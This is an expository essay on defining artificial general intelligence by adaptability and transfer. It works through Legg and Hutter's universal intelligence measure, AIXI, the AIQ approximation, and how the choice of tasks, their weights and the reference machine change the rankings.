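# Defining artificial general intelligence as transfer across tasks, and the problem of measuring adaptability by expected value

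## Two ideas of general intelligence: doing many tasks and learning new ones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could handle many different kinds of problem, as people do. The term has no agreed definition. Some researchers define AGI by what a system can already do, while others define it by how well a system learns to do new things and how much it carries over from old tasks to new ones. To express learning ability as a number, the second group usually scores the system's learning on many tasks and averages the scores, after deciding how much each task should count. A task here means an environment and a rule that scores what the system does in it, such as a game and its points, or an exam and its marking scheme.

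Suppose two systems each win sixteen of the twenty board games in a test. The developers of one system had the list of games beforehand and wrote a good strategy for each. The other system had never played any of them, but worked out a strategy for each game over a hundred practice rounds. If the test switched to twenty games that nobody had prepared for, the first system would probably lose nearly all of them, while the second might well win as many as before. Which system is more general?

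The two systems score equally on the original test, so it cannot distinguish them. Many people would still pick the learning system, and *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) gives a reason. When a program solves a hard problem without having acquired the knowledge the problem requires, observers tend to conclude afterwards that the developers solved it rather than the machine. For example, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) remark in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until people reworked it.

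### Doing and learning

Under a performance definition, a system is an AGI if it can already do enough tasks well enough. An adaptability definition is instead based on how well the system learns tasks it was not ready for. Most working definitions are of the first type, according to IEEE's topic page *Artificial general intelligence*, and take AGI to mean matching the breadth of human cognitive performance. Both ideas are much older than the current debate. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) brings together about seventy definitions, including one that equates intelligence with "doing well at a broad range of tasks" and another that equates it with "the capacity to acquire capacity". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) places published definitions of AGI on the same spectrum, from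 AI that can learn to do tasks to AI that can do them out of the box.

The two ideas overlap. If the range of tasks is wide enough, developers cannot prepare a system for all of them, so it can do well only by learning. Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they hold that this implicitly covers learning and adapting, because an agent needs both to succeed so widely. Goldfeder and colleagues read the same definition as putting ability above adaptability. Both readings have some merit, because preparation can replace learning when the list of tasks is short and known in advance, but not when it is open-ended. A definition based on adaptability also depends on performance, since the only outward sign that a system has learned something is that it now does better than it did.

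The two ideas disagree partly about time. A young child learns faster than an adult but can do less, so whether the child is as intelligent depends on which idea we use. Legg and Hutter argue that someone who solves a difficult problem at once may just have seen it before, and that someone who takes a very long time may have tried every possible answer. They place intelligence between these extremes, in learning as quickly as the problem allows.

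Psychologists have had this difficulty when testing people. Most intelligence tests are static, meaning they examine what a person knows and can work out on the spot. Someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may do badly on them. In a dynamic test, the tester sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt and observes how the person adjusts. Such tests cost more and leave more room for the tester's bias, which is partly why few people use them. Legg and Hutter expect that a program could do the tester's job when the test is for machines.

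The gap between the two kinds of test matters more for machines than for people, as Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, explains in a paper on how to define AI. People start life with rather similar problem-solving abilities, so an adult who solves more problems has probably learned better, and a static test measures learning indirectly. A computer system's score is not reliable evidence of learning, because engineers can build or train the system for the test and leave it unable to learn anything else.

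### Two informal definitions: Wang and MIRI

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge and resources are insufficient when the system has a fixed capacity for processing information, new tasks can arrive at any moment and be about anything, and those tasks lose their value if the system answers too late. Such a system cannot rely on a ready-made procedure. It adapts by using its past experience to predict the future and to divide its limited resources among the demands on it. On this view, a fixed ability is the opposite of intelligence, however impressive it is, so a sorting program has no intelligence even though it is useful.

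Wang's definition is awkward to measure because it treats adaptation as the attempt to adapt, while tests mostly record results. If the future turns out unlike the past, a system's adjustments may make things worse and still count as adaptation. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, accepts much of the definition but proposes a slightly larger role for success at tasks. Anyone who wants to express adaptability as an average of scores has to give success at least that large a role.

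*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, links general intelligence to the ability to transfer learning from one domain to others. It describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs of the day. This system would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Individual people also have uneven abilities, so unevenness alone doesn't rule out general intelligence. But the Kludge AI may lack the ability to solve fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary settings, or to use in one domain what it learned in another.

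Oddly, the post then leans towards a performance test, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's "employment test", which requires a machine to be able to do the economically important jobs that people do. MIRI connects this test to learning by observing that hardly anyone could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs, but that an AGI could presumably train itself for them quickly. The machine would pass by learning, so its performance would be evidence that it can learn. This is a reasonable position, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because a sufficiently large Kludge AI could pass the same exams.

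### Adaptation is not transfer

Wang's definition mainly concerns how a system handles whatever it encounters, while the passage in the MIRI post concerns what one domain contributes to another. Discussions of AGI often call both "learning", but they are different quantities. Adaptation is improvement on a new task through experience with that task, and transfer is the change in performance or learning on a new task due to experience with other tasks.

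Learning within a game and transfer between games can each occur without the other. A system that erases its memory after every game may learn each game well but never benefit from earlier ones. A system whose strategy was built up over a thousand earlier games and then frozen may play a new game well from the first move but never improve at it.

The measurements differ too. To measure adaptation, a tester compares the same system at two moments within a task. To measure transfer, the tester needs a from-scratch baseline, that is, the same kind of system without the earlier experience. Take some invented scores, out of 100, on a new game:

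| | Round 1 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|
| With experience of earlier games | 50 | 80 |
| From scratch | 10 | 70 |

The experienced system improves by 30 points within the game and the from-scratch system by 60. Transfer is the difference between their scores in the same round, which is 40 points in the first round and 10 in the last. A tester who looked only at improvement would rank the from-scratch system higher, even though it scores lower in both rounds, because it had more room to improve.

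*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI by a set of axioms that keeps the two ideas separate. The adaptivity axiom requires the system to reach a set level of performance on most tasks after limited experience within each task. The transfer axiom requires a system with earlier exposure to other tasks to outperform a counterpart that starts from scratch on new tasks, on average and by a fixed margin. The transfer axiom does test for transfer, but the adaptivity axiom is a looser test of adaptivity. Because it requires a level of performance rather than an improvement, a system that could already do the tasks at the outset can satisfy it without learning anything.

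### Agents, rewards and averages

To turn these ideas into an average, researchers mostly use a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An agent is whatever acts, such as a program, an animal or a person at a keyboard. The environment is what it acts on. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing.

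Legg and Hutter illustrate the framework with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads before the coins settle. The player keeps the coins, worth a dollar in total, if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward.

The expected value of a quantity is its average over all possible cases, with each case weighted by its probability. Two fair coins can fall in four equally likely ways, and two of these show exactly one head. An agent that always guesses "one" therefore has an expected reward per round of

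¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.50 dollars.

An agent that always guesses "two" can expect 0.25.

Suppose that instead of one task there are three, each using a different kind of coin: fair coins, coins that land heads nine times in ten, and coins that land tails nine times in ten. Half of all games use fair coins, and a quarter use each biased kind. These proportions are a task distribution, meaning the probabilities or weights that determine how much each task counts in an average. With either biased kind, the probability of exactly one head is 0.18, and the probability of the most likely result (two heads or none, depending on the bias) is 0.81.

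Three agents play games of a hundred rounds. The stubborn agent always guesses "one". Its expected reward is ½ × 0.50 + ¼ × 0.18 + ¼ × 0.18 = 0.34 dollars per round, or $34.00 per game. The learning agent guesses "one" for ten rounds while it counts heads. We assume this is enough to identify its coins, and it makes the best guess from then on. Its expected reward is then ½ × 0.50 + ¼ × 0.81 + ¼ × 0.81 = 0.655 dollars per round, which gives 10 × 0.34 + 90 × 0.655 = $62.35 for the whole game. The prepared agent has a programmer who knows that each kind of coin has its own colour and has written down the best guess for each, so it expects $0.655 in every round, or $65.50 per game.

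As in the opening puzzle, expected reward ranks the agent that learned nothing above the agent that learned, because learning takes time and knowledge built in by the programmer is available from the start. If every game used fair coins, all three agents would have an expected reward of exactly $50, and the average would not reflect learning at all.

### Weights for endlessly many tasks

Assigning weights to a few tasks is easy, but infinitely many tasks can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Some tasks therefore have to count more than others. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, a well-known proposal, gives simpler environments more weight, which requires a measure of simplicity.

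The measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a given universal computer. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A long string of coin-toss results nearly always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it. Environments also have complexities, since a program can describe how an environment responds to the agent's actions. The rules of the coin game take a few lines of code, far fewer than a detailed simulation of a city's traffic.

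People use a rough version of this preference for simpler rules all the time. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. Legg and Hutter give a five-term polynomial that also fits the four numbers but continues with 58. People choose "add two" because it is shorter.

Program length depends on the computer that runs the program, called the reference machine. Changing the reference machine raises the complexity of any object by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines, and that length is the same for all objects. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so in practice people have to approximate it.

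### What an expected-value definition has to fix

For a finite list of tasks, every measure of this type has the same simple form. If an agent A has the scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ on n tasks with weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ that add up to 1, then its overall value is

M(A) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

The formula is almost empty until someone makes five choices.

- Which tasks are on the list? Twenty games that the developers know in advance reward preparation. Games that nobody has seen reward learning.
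- What weight does each task get? The three coin-guessers tie under one set of weights and lie far apart under another. Majumdar concludes that the statement that some system "is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker names a task distribution.
- What is the score on a single task? It could be the level the agent reaches in the end, its total reward along the way, its improvement, or the time it needs to reach a given level. The learning agent matches the prepared one on final level and falls $3.15 short on total reward.
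- What credit does earlier experience get? Plain expected reward ignores where a skill came from. A designer who cares can subtract the score of a from-scratch baseline, which rewards useful experience, or can set the skill gained against the knowledge and experience that went into it, which penalises a system for needing a lot of either.
- How do the scores combine? A weighted mean is the usual answer, but a mean of 50 can come from 50 on every task or from 100 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Majumdar therefore also defines a stricter figure, the highest score that the system reaches on all but a small share of the tasks.

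## Expected reward over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence covers all five choices in one formula. The tasks are all the environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. The score on each task is the agent's expected total reward, with no separate credit for earlier experience, and the overall value is the weighted sum of these scores. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale that would apply to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of adaptability, later rejected that aim.

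### The score in one environment

Let π be the agent and μ the environment. Given the full history of observations, rewards and actions so far, π gives the probability of each possible action, and μ gives the probability of each observation and reward that might follow. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in or what to do there. Legg and Hutter convey goals through rewards, as people do when they train dogs with treats, because many agents cannot understand instructions.

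Rewards arrive over time, so the measure needs a rule for adding them up. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. The other explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 per round on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent leads 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and leads 936 to 900 by round 1,000. Which agent is better depends on how much weight the measure gives to later rewards.

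The usual solution is a discount factor. If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, for example, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. But whatever the factor, some tasks require planning further ahead, and Legg and Hutter did not want a measure with an adjustable setting. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then sets how its rewards are spread over time, so no further discounting is needed. The expected total reward, V, always lies between 0 and 1.

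Suppose an environment has two buttons. Pressing the left one brings a reward of ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on, while pressing the right one brings nothing. An agent that always presses left collects a total of 1. Another agent presses a button at random in the first round, learns from the result which button brings rewards, and presses that one from then on. Half the time it collects 1, and half the time it misses the first reward and collects ½, so its V is 0.75. This is 0.25 less than the first agent's V because the second agent has to learn which button to press.

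### From one environment to all of them

The list of environments should be as long as possible, but some environments have no finite description, and no computer could run a test in them. Legg and Hutter therefore include only the computable ones, in which a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward. Environments that involve chance can be included, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result.

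This leaves infinitely many environments, which cannot all have the same positive weight, so a plain average over them does not exist. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) notes in a footnote that there is no uniform probability distribution over the whole numbers. Averaging over the first thousand environments on a list, then the first million, and so on does not solve the problem, because the limit can depend on the list's order.

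Equal weights would be a poor choice even for a finite list of environments, if the list contained every possibility. In a two-round game where one of two buttons wins each round, there are four possible versions: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. If all four count equally, every agent wins half its rounds on average, because the first round gives no information about the second. An agent can benefit from experience only if regular environments count for more than irregular ones. Critics have argued that "no free lunch" theorems, which generalise this result, make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their measure does not use.

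Their weight for an environment μ is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about one millionth. They justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

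Legg and Hutter illustrate their reasoning with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no, so after a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes. But the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive, doing better than the sensible player in that environment. The same game without the shooting needs no special rule for round thirteen, so it is simpler and has more weight. Averaging over both environments therefore gives the sensible player credit for a choice that was right given the evidence.

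Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment with an intricate structure can still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Such an environment is easy, but it has a low weight because its description is long.

Putting the pieces together, the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose rewards cannot total more than 1. Legg and Hutter measure program length on a type of reference machine for which the weights add up to at most 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

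The limit on rewards is essential. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe has a weight of about one billionth, but if it could give a reward of a trillion, it would contribute about 931 to the sum and outweigh everything else. Without a limit, several agents could have infinite scores, making it impossible to rank them.

The weights depend on the reference machine and heavily favour simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

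### A specialist can outscore a generalist

People often describe universal intelligence as a measure of generality. A small example with three environments shows that this is only partly right.

| | Environment A (weight ½) | Environment B (weight ¼) | Environment C (weight ⅛) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

The specialist scores perfectly in the simplest environment and zero in the other two, yet its weighted sum is higher than that of the generalist, which does moderately well in all three. To beat the specialist, the generalist would have to score more than 4/7, or about 0.57, in all three. Dividing both sums by the total weight of ⅞ gives 0.571 for the specialist and 0.5 for the generalist, so the order doesn't change.

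Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would have a very low score because it plays only chess. That is true, but chess is also fairly complex, so its weight is small. In the table, a specialist in environment C would score only 0.125, though it is just as narrow as the specialist in A. Adding up weighted rewards does not in itself penalise narrowness, because the score depends on the total weight of an agent's successes.

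A score near the maximum does imply breadth. The maximum score in this example is 0.875, so an agent that scores 0.8 has lost at most 0.075 of weighted reward in any one environment. Its reward must be at least 0.85 in A, 0.7 in B and 0.4 in C. A middling score could come from an agent that excels in a few environments or from one that is mediocre in many. In the full sum, a single environment is unlikely to have half the weight, since even a very simple one usually takes several bits to describe. But the same arithmetic applies to any small group of simple environments.

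### Does the formula measure adaptability?

To test whether the formula measures adaptability, we can add to the two-button example a mirror-image environment in which the right button gives the reward. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so no fixed habit can do well in both. The table compares three agents: one that always presses left, one that guesses at random in the first round and then adapts, and one that presses left first and then adapts.

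| | V if left pays | V if right pays | Sum with weights ½ and ¼ | Sum with weights ½ and 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guess, then adapt | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.4219 |
| Left, then adapt | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5313 |

When the mirror image has a reasonable weight, both learning agents beat the one with a fixed habit. When its weight is small, the agent with the fixed habit beats the one that starts with a guess, because the guessing agent loses more reward by learning in the common case than it gains in the rare one. The effect of learning on the score therefore depends on the weights.

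The agent that presses left first has the highest sum in both columns. It gets 0.5 of its 0.625 from its initial bet and 0.125 from revising that bet. The total alone does not show how much the agent learned.

Legg and Hutter think their measure captures learning. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), an earlier and shorter statement of the idea, they explain that an intelligent agent may not be the best in any particular environment, especially before it has had time to learn, but that it counts as intelligent because it learns to do well in many. The 2007 paper adds that universal intelligence does not take into account how much computation an agent uses but does test how quickly the agent learns from data.

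They support this by ranking some simple agents. A basic learner keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. They expect it to score higher than both a random agent and Deep Blue, because it can exploit some regularity in many environments. But it fails in an environment that gives reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, because it doesn't record its previous action. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can learn to alternate. A more advanced agent also plans two rounds ahead, which helps in a playground game where climbing the slide earns no reward, but sliding down afterwards earns more than resting at the bottom.

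Each agent in this series can learn a kind of regularity that the one before it misses, and Legg and Hutter expect it to score higher in general. This is plausible, though a bigger table takes longer to fill, so a more flexible learner may do worse in environments that give most of their reward early.

The formula refers only to behaviour. Two agents that act identically after every history get the same score, even if one learns and the other looks up each response in a huge table prepared in advance. The philosopher Ned Block used such a machine to argue that behaviour can't establish intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how an agent works inside if it succeeds in a huge range of environments. This is a fair answer for a definition of ability, but it is less satisfactory for a definition of adaptability, which has to distinguish acquiring a skill from already having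 it.

The sum also has no term for transfer. It treats each environment separately, and nothing the agent learns in one carries over to the next. When Legg and Hutter discuss testing agents on a list of environments from simple to complex, they call for resetting the agent's state so that it cannot "cheat" by learning how the list works. A single computable environment could consist of many different games in a row, and an agent that used its experience of early games in later ones would earn more reward there. But V is a single number for the whole environment, and the benefit of transfer can't be separated out from it.

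The criticism that universal intelligence measures ability rather than adaptability is therefore mostly correct. But the ability it measures is success in unfamiliar environments over a whole lifetime, which is hard to achieve without learning.

To apply the measure to a current language model, one must decide when the model's lifetime begins. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) compare language models with AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. They say that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, its right counterpart is a model's architecture and training algorithm together, scored on average over the model's lifetime. Anyone comparing AIXI with an already trained model should first give AIXI the same training data, because otherwise the model would start with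 experience that AIXI lacked.

### AIXI and the top of the scale

Legg and Hutter derived their measure, universal intelligence, from Hutter's earlier work on AIXI. AIXI initially treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is and gives simpler hypotheses more weight, exactly as in the formula. After each observation it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the observation well gain weight relative to those that predicted it badly. It then works out the possible futures under the remaining hypotheses and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

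In the example with two buttons, AIXI would press left first if the environment where left gives reward is the simpler one. If no reward came, it would rule out that environment and switch. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It tries an unfamiliar action when the information is likely to bring more reward later, and it stops when further information would not be worth the reward given up to get it.

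AIXI has the highest universal intelligence almost by construction, because it maximises expected reward under the same weights as the measure. It is not the best agent in every environment, since an agent that always presses right would beat it in an environment that rewards pressing right. AIXI gets the top score without knowledge of particular tasks, but its preference for simple explanations is also a form of built-in knowledge, and it matches the measure's weights exactly.

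Nobody can build AIXI or compute any agent's exact score. Finding the complexity of an environment requires checking whether any shorter program describes the same environment. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. AIXI would also have to consider every possible future under infinitely many hypotheses. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. AIXI also has a more philosophical problem. It is incomputable, so it is not among its own hypotheses and cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI. A recent extension of the theory allows for other universal agents.

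Legg and Hutter defend an incomputable definition by comparing intelligence with randomness. If "random" meant passing a fixed list of statistical tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define the concept properly and accept that each practical test is imperfect. A test made up of twenty known games has the same weakness as the fixed list, because developers can prepare a program for those games. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite set of tasks, which is easy to compute but lets developers prepare a program for those tasks.

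### A practical approximation

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the formula into a test that people could run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Its main trick is to sample programs by choosing their bits at random, which avoids calculating complexities. A particular 10-bit program is four times as likely to appear as a particular 12-bit one, so a plain average over the sample already gives shorter programs more weight. Every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, not just the shortest.

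The programs are in BF, a minimal language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added an instruction for producing random symbols. In each round, the program reads the agent's latest actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness discarded programs that exceeded 1,000 computing steps in a round, never read an input, or never wrote an output. The first bit of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

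They ran six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the order from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which scored zero.
2. Freq, which usually repeats the action with the best average reward and ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions.
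5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI that simulates possible futures.

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter episodes all the learning agents scored lower because they had less time to learn, and their order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, whose complex model of the world seemed slow to learn but the most powerful in the end. The length of the episode therefore determines how much the test favours quick learners over agents that eventually reach a higher level. Legg and Hutter had tried to remove this kind of setting from the definition, but the working test reintroduced it.

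The results are some evidence that the formula ranks simple learners sensibly, though they cover only six small programs. Legg and Veness found that minor changes to the reference machine, such as allowing 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, made no qualitative difference. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiment and obtained similar results for Freq and the three forms of Q-learning but not for MC-AIXI. Changing the number of available actions had some effect this time. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but dependent on the reference machine and its settings.

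Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, later applied the test to two deep reinforcement learning methods, which train neural networks through rewards. Given enough training, the methods' best scores were comparable with those of ordinary Q-learning, but with little training the differences were large. Scores at several training lengths are therefore more informative about adaptability than the final score alone. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the work to a neural-network version of Q-learning.

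### Games instead of random programs

Random programs make strange environments. Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five symbols were dull, while many with thirty were incomprehensible to a human reader. Schaul and colleagues proposed sampling games instead. A game description language specifies a game's rules compactly, and a computer could generate new games by sampling valid descriptions. Games have natural scores and test many different skills, and some, such as Go, have great depth despite short rules.

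To make the measure computable, Schaul and colleagues define a game's complexity as the length of its description plus the logarithm of its running time. If the logarithm has base 2, a game that takes 20 bits to describe and 1,024 steps to run has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30. They expect many sampled games to be trivial or impossible, but argue that this would not bias the ranking of agents much, since almost all agents would win the trivial games and lose the impossible ones.

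Their proposal also splits each task into a learning phase and an evaluation phase, and counts only the rewards from the evaluation phase. The agent has a fixed amount of time for the task and decides when to switch phases. Schaul and colleagues considered scoring the improvement between early and late attempts, but an agent could exploit that by playing badly on purpose at the start. Counting the reward from all attempts may make agents too cautious to explore.

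The learning phase solves both problems, but it leaves the agent's performance while learning out of the score. In the two-button example, an agent that always presses left and one that has to learn to do so would both get full marks in environments where left gives the reward, as long as the learner had time for a single practice round. The proposed test therefore measures whether an agent can become good at a new game within the time limit, but gives no credit for learning faster than that.

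In Stanford's General Game Playing Competition, agents played a variety of unfamiliar games but received the complete rules of each, which favoured reasoning over learning.

### Later uses

The most recent test in this tradition goes back to letter puzzles. In the original C-test, from 1998, the test-taker finds the next item in a sequence such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and each puzzle is graded by the length and running time of the program that generates the sequence. Legg and Hutter considered the test a close relative of their own measure but criticised it as static, because the person or machine taking it only watches a sequence and never acts on anything. Calculating the complexities was also laborious, and Legg and Veness report that a single 15-symbol program required more than 2 trillion program runs.

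*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) replaces the tiny computer behind the C-test with a language model. Prompts in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", serve as the programs. A puzzle's difficulty combines the prompt's improbability in bits, according to the model given the start of the sequence, and the logarithm of the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model processes to produce the answer. The twelve language models tested did worse on harder items, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and performance.

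This lets testers set puzzles of known difficulty that no current system can solve. But the test deliberately allows for general knowledge, so a system can succeed by recalling a list instead of working out a pattern. It also has no rounds of feedback in which a system could show learning. Its mathematics of complexity comes from the same tradition as universal intelligence, but it lacks the part that makes universal intelligence sensitive to adaptation.

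Genewein and colleagues use the original measure more loosely. They describe AGI and superintelligence as regions on a continuum of universal intelligence that ends at AIXI, without computing scores or setting thresholds. Their working definition of AGI is instead based on performance, at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

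## How the choice and weighting of tasks changes the answer

In the example with three environments, the specialist scored 0.5 and the generalist 0.4375, because the one environment the specialist had mastered carried the most weight. Suppose the weights are reversed, while the agents and their rewards stay the same.

| | Environment A (weight ⅛) | Environment B (weight ¼) | Environment C (weight ½) | Weighted sum |
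|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

The specialist's score falls to 0.125, while the generalist's stays at 0.4375 because it does equally well in every environment. The specialist scores higher than the generalist whenever environment A has more than half of the total weight, and lower whenever it has less.

If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it has the higher weighted sum under any positive weights. But Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no agent has this advantage over another when the list contains all computable environments. If two agents ever earn different rewards, there must be some history after which they act differently. Suppose one presses left and the other presses right. One computable environment reproduces that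 history, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that presses left and nothing to any other. Another environment does the same for pressing right. Each agent therefore beats the other in some environment, and any ranking of the two depends on the weights.

### Under equal weights, all learners tie

Equal weights, which may look neutral, made all agents tie in the two-round button game. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates these theorems with a slightly larger example. Every morning for three days, someone guesses whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous days. There are eight possible histories of the oatmeal and 128 possible rules for guessing. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.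 If all eight histories count equally, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

This happens because a guess, together with whether it was right, determines what the oatmeal was like. Under a given rule, each pattern of results, such as right, wrong, right, can therefore come from only one history. There are eight patterns and eight histories, so every rule produces all eight patterns, but different rules produce them in different histories.

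The standard theorem concerns classification, in which a learner sees some labelled cases and predicts the labels of others. If there are two possible labels and the training set leaves out some cases, any learner will mislabel half of the left-out cases on average, when every possible way of labelling all the cases is weighted equally. Cases in the training set don't count, so memorising them doesn't improve the score. The result assumes that the score is a plain count of mistakes, and it need not hold for other scores.

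The average gives every labelling the same weight, whether or not it has a pattern, so the next label is equally likely to be either one however many cases a learner has seen. All learners therefore perform equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that averaging in this way amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

In a world with patterns, some learners can expect to make fewer mistakes than others. Suppose the oatmeal tends to stay the same, so that "always tasty" and "never tasty" have a probability of 0.35 each and the other six histories 0.05 each. One learner guesses "tasty" on the first day and then expects each day to be like the last. Another starts with the same guess but then always expects a change. The table gives their expected share of mistakes. In the last column, the two histories that alternate every day have a probability of 0.35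 each instead.

| | All histories equal | Oatmeal tends to stay the same | Oatmeal tends to alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no change | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Expects a change | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that the uniform average is a tool for proving results and not a description of the world. Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, puts the general point as a formula for algorithms that search for good solutions. The probability that an algorithm reaches a given level of performance is

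Σ P(f) × D(f),

where the sum runs over all problems f, P(f) is the probability of meeting that problem, and D(f) is the probability that the algorithm reaches that level on it. P describes only the world and D only the algorithm, so performance depends on how well the two match.

Wolpert also warns that showing the real world isn't uniform does not justify any particular learner, because the world's pattern might be the wrong one for that learner, as in the table's last column. If we average equally over all distributions, instead of over all problems, every algorithm ties again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average needs justification as much as the first did, and that Wolpert hasn't given any. They defend a weaker claim that involves no averaging: for any rule that turns data into predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well.

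Even the weaker statement is a problem for the idea that an AGI can "learn anything", because every learner has built-in assumptions that suit some situations and not others. Legg and Hutter correctly answer the theorems by saying that their measure doesn't use equal weights. But this means that the measure's preference for short programs determines which learners count as good. Wolpert makes a similar remark about an attempt to refute the theorems with algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Kolmogorov complexity. The attempt assumes that shorter programs are more likely, so it naturally finds that some learners do better than others.

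The theorems apply to testers too. Someone who chooses the system with the best results so far is predicting that it will also do best on new tasks. Under a uniform average over tasks, choosing the system with the worst results would work just as well. Hardly anyone would do that, and contests with hidden test data also assume that good results so far predict good results on new tasks. According to Wolpert, nobody has managed to state formally what the world must be like for this assumption to be justified.

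### The reference machine can reverse the ranking

Changing the reference machine can change an environment's complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, so a translator of only 30 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a billion.

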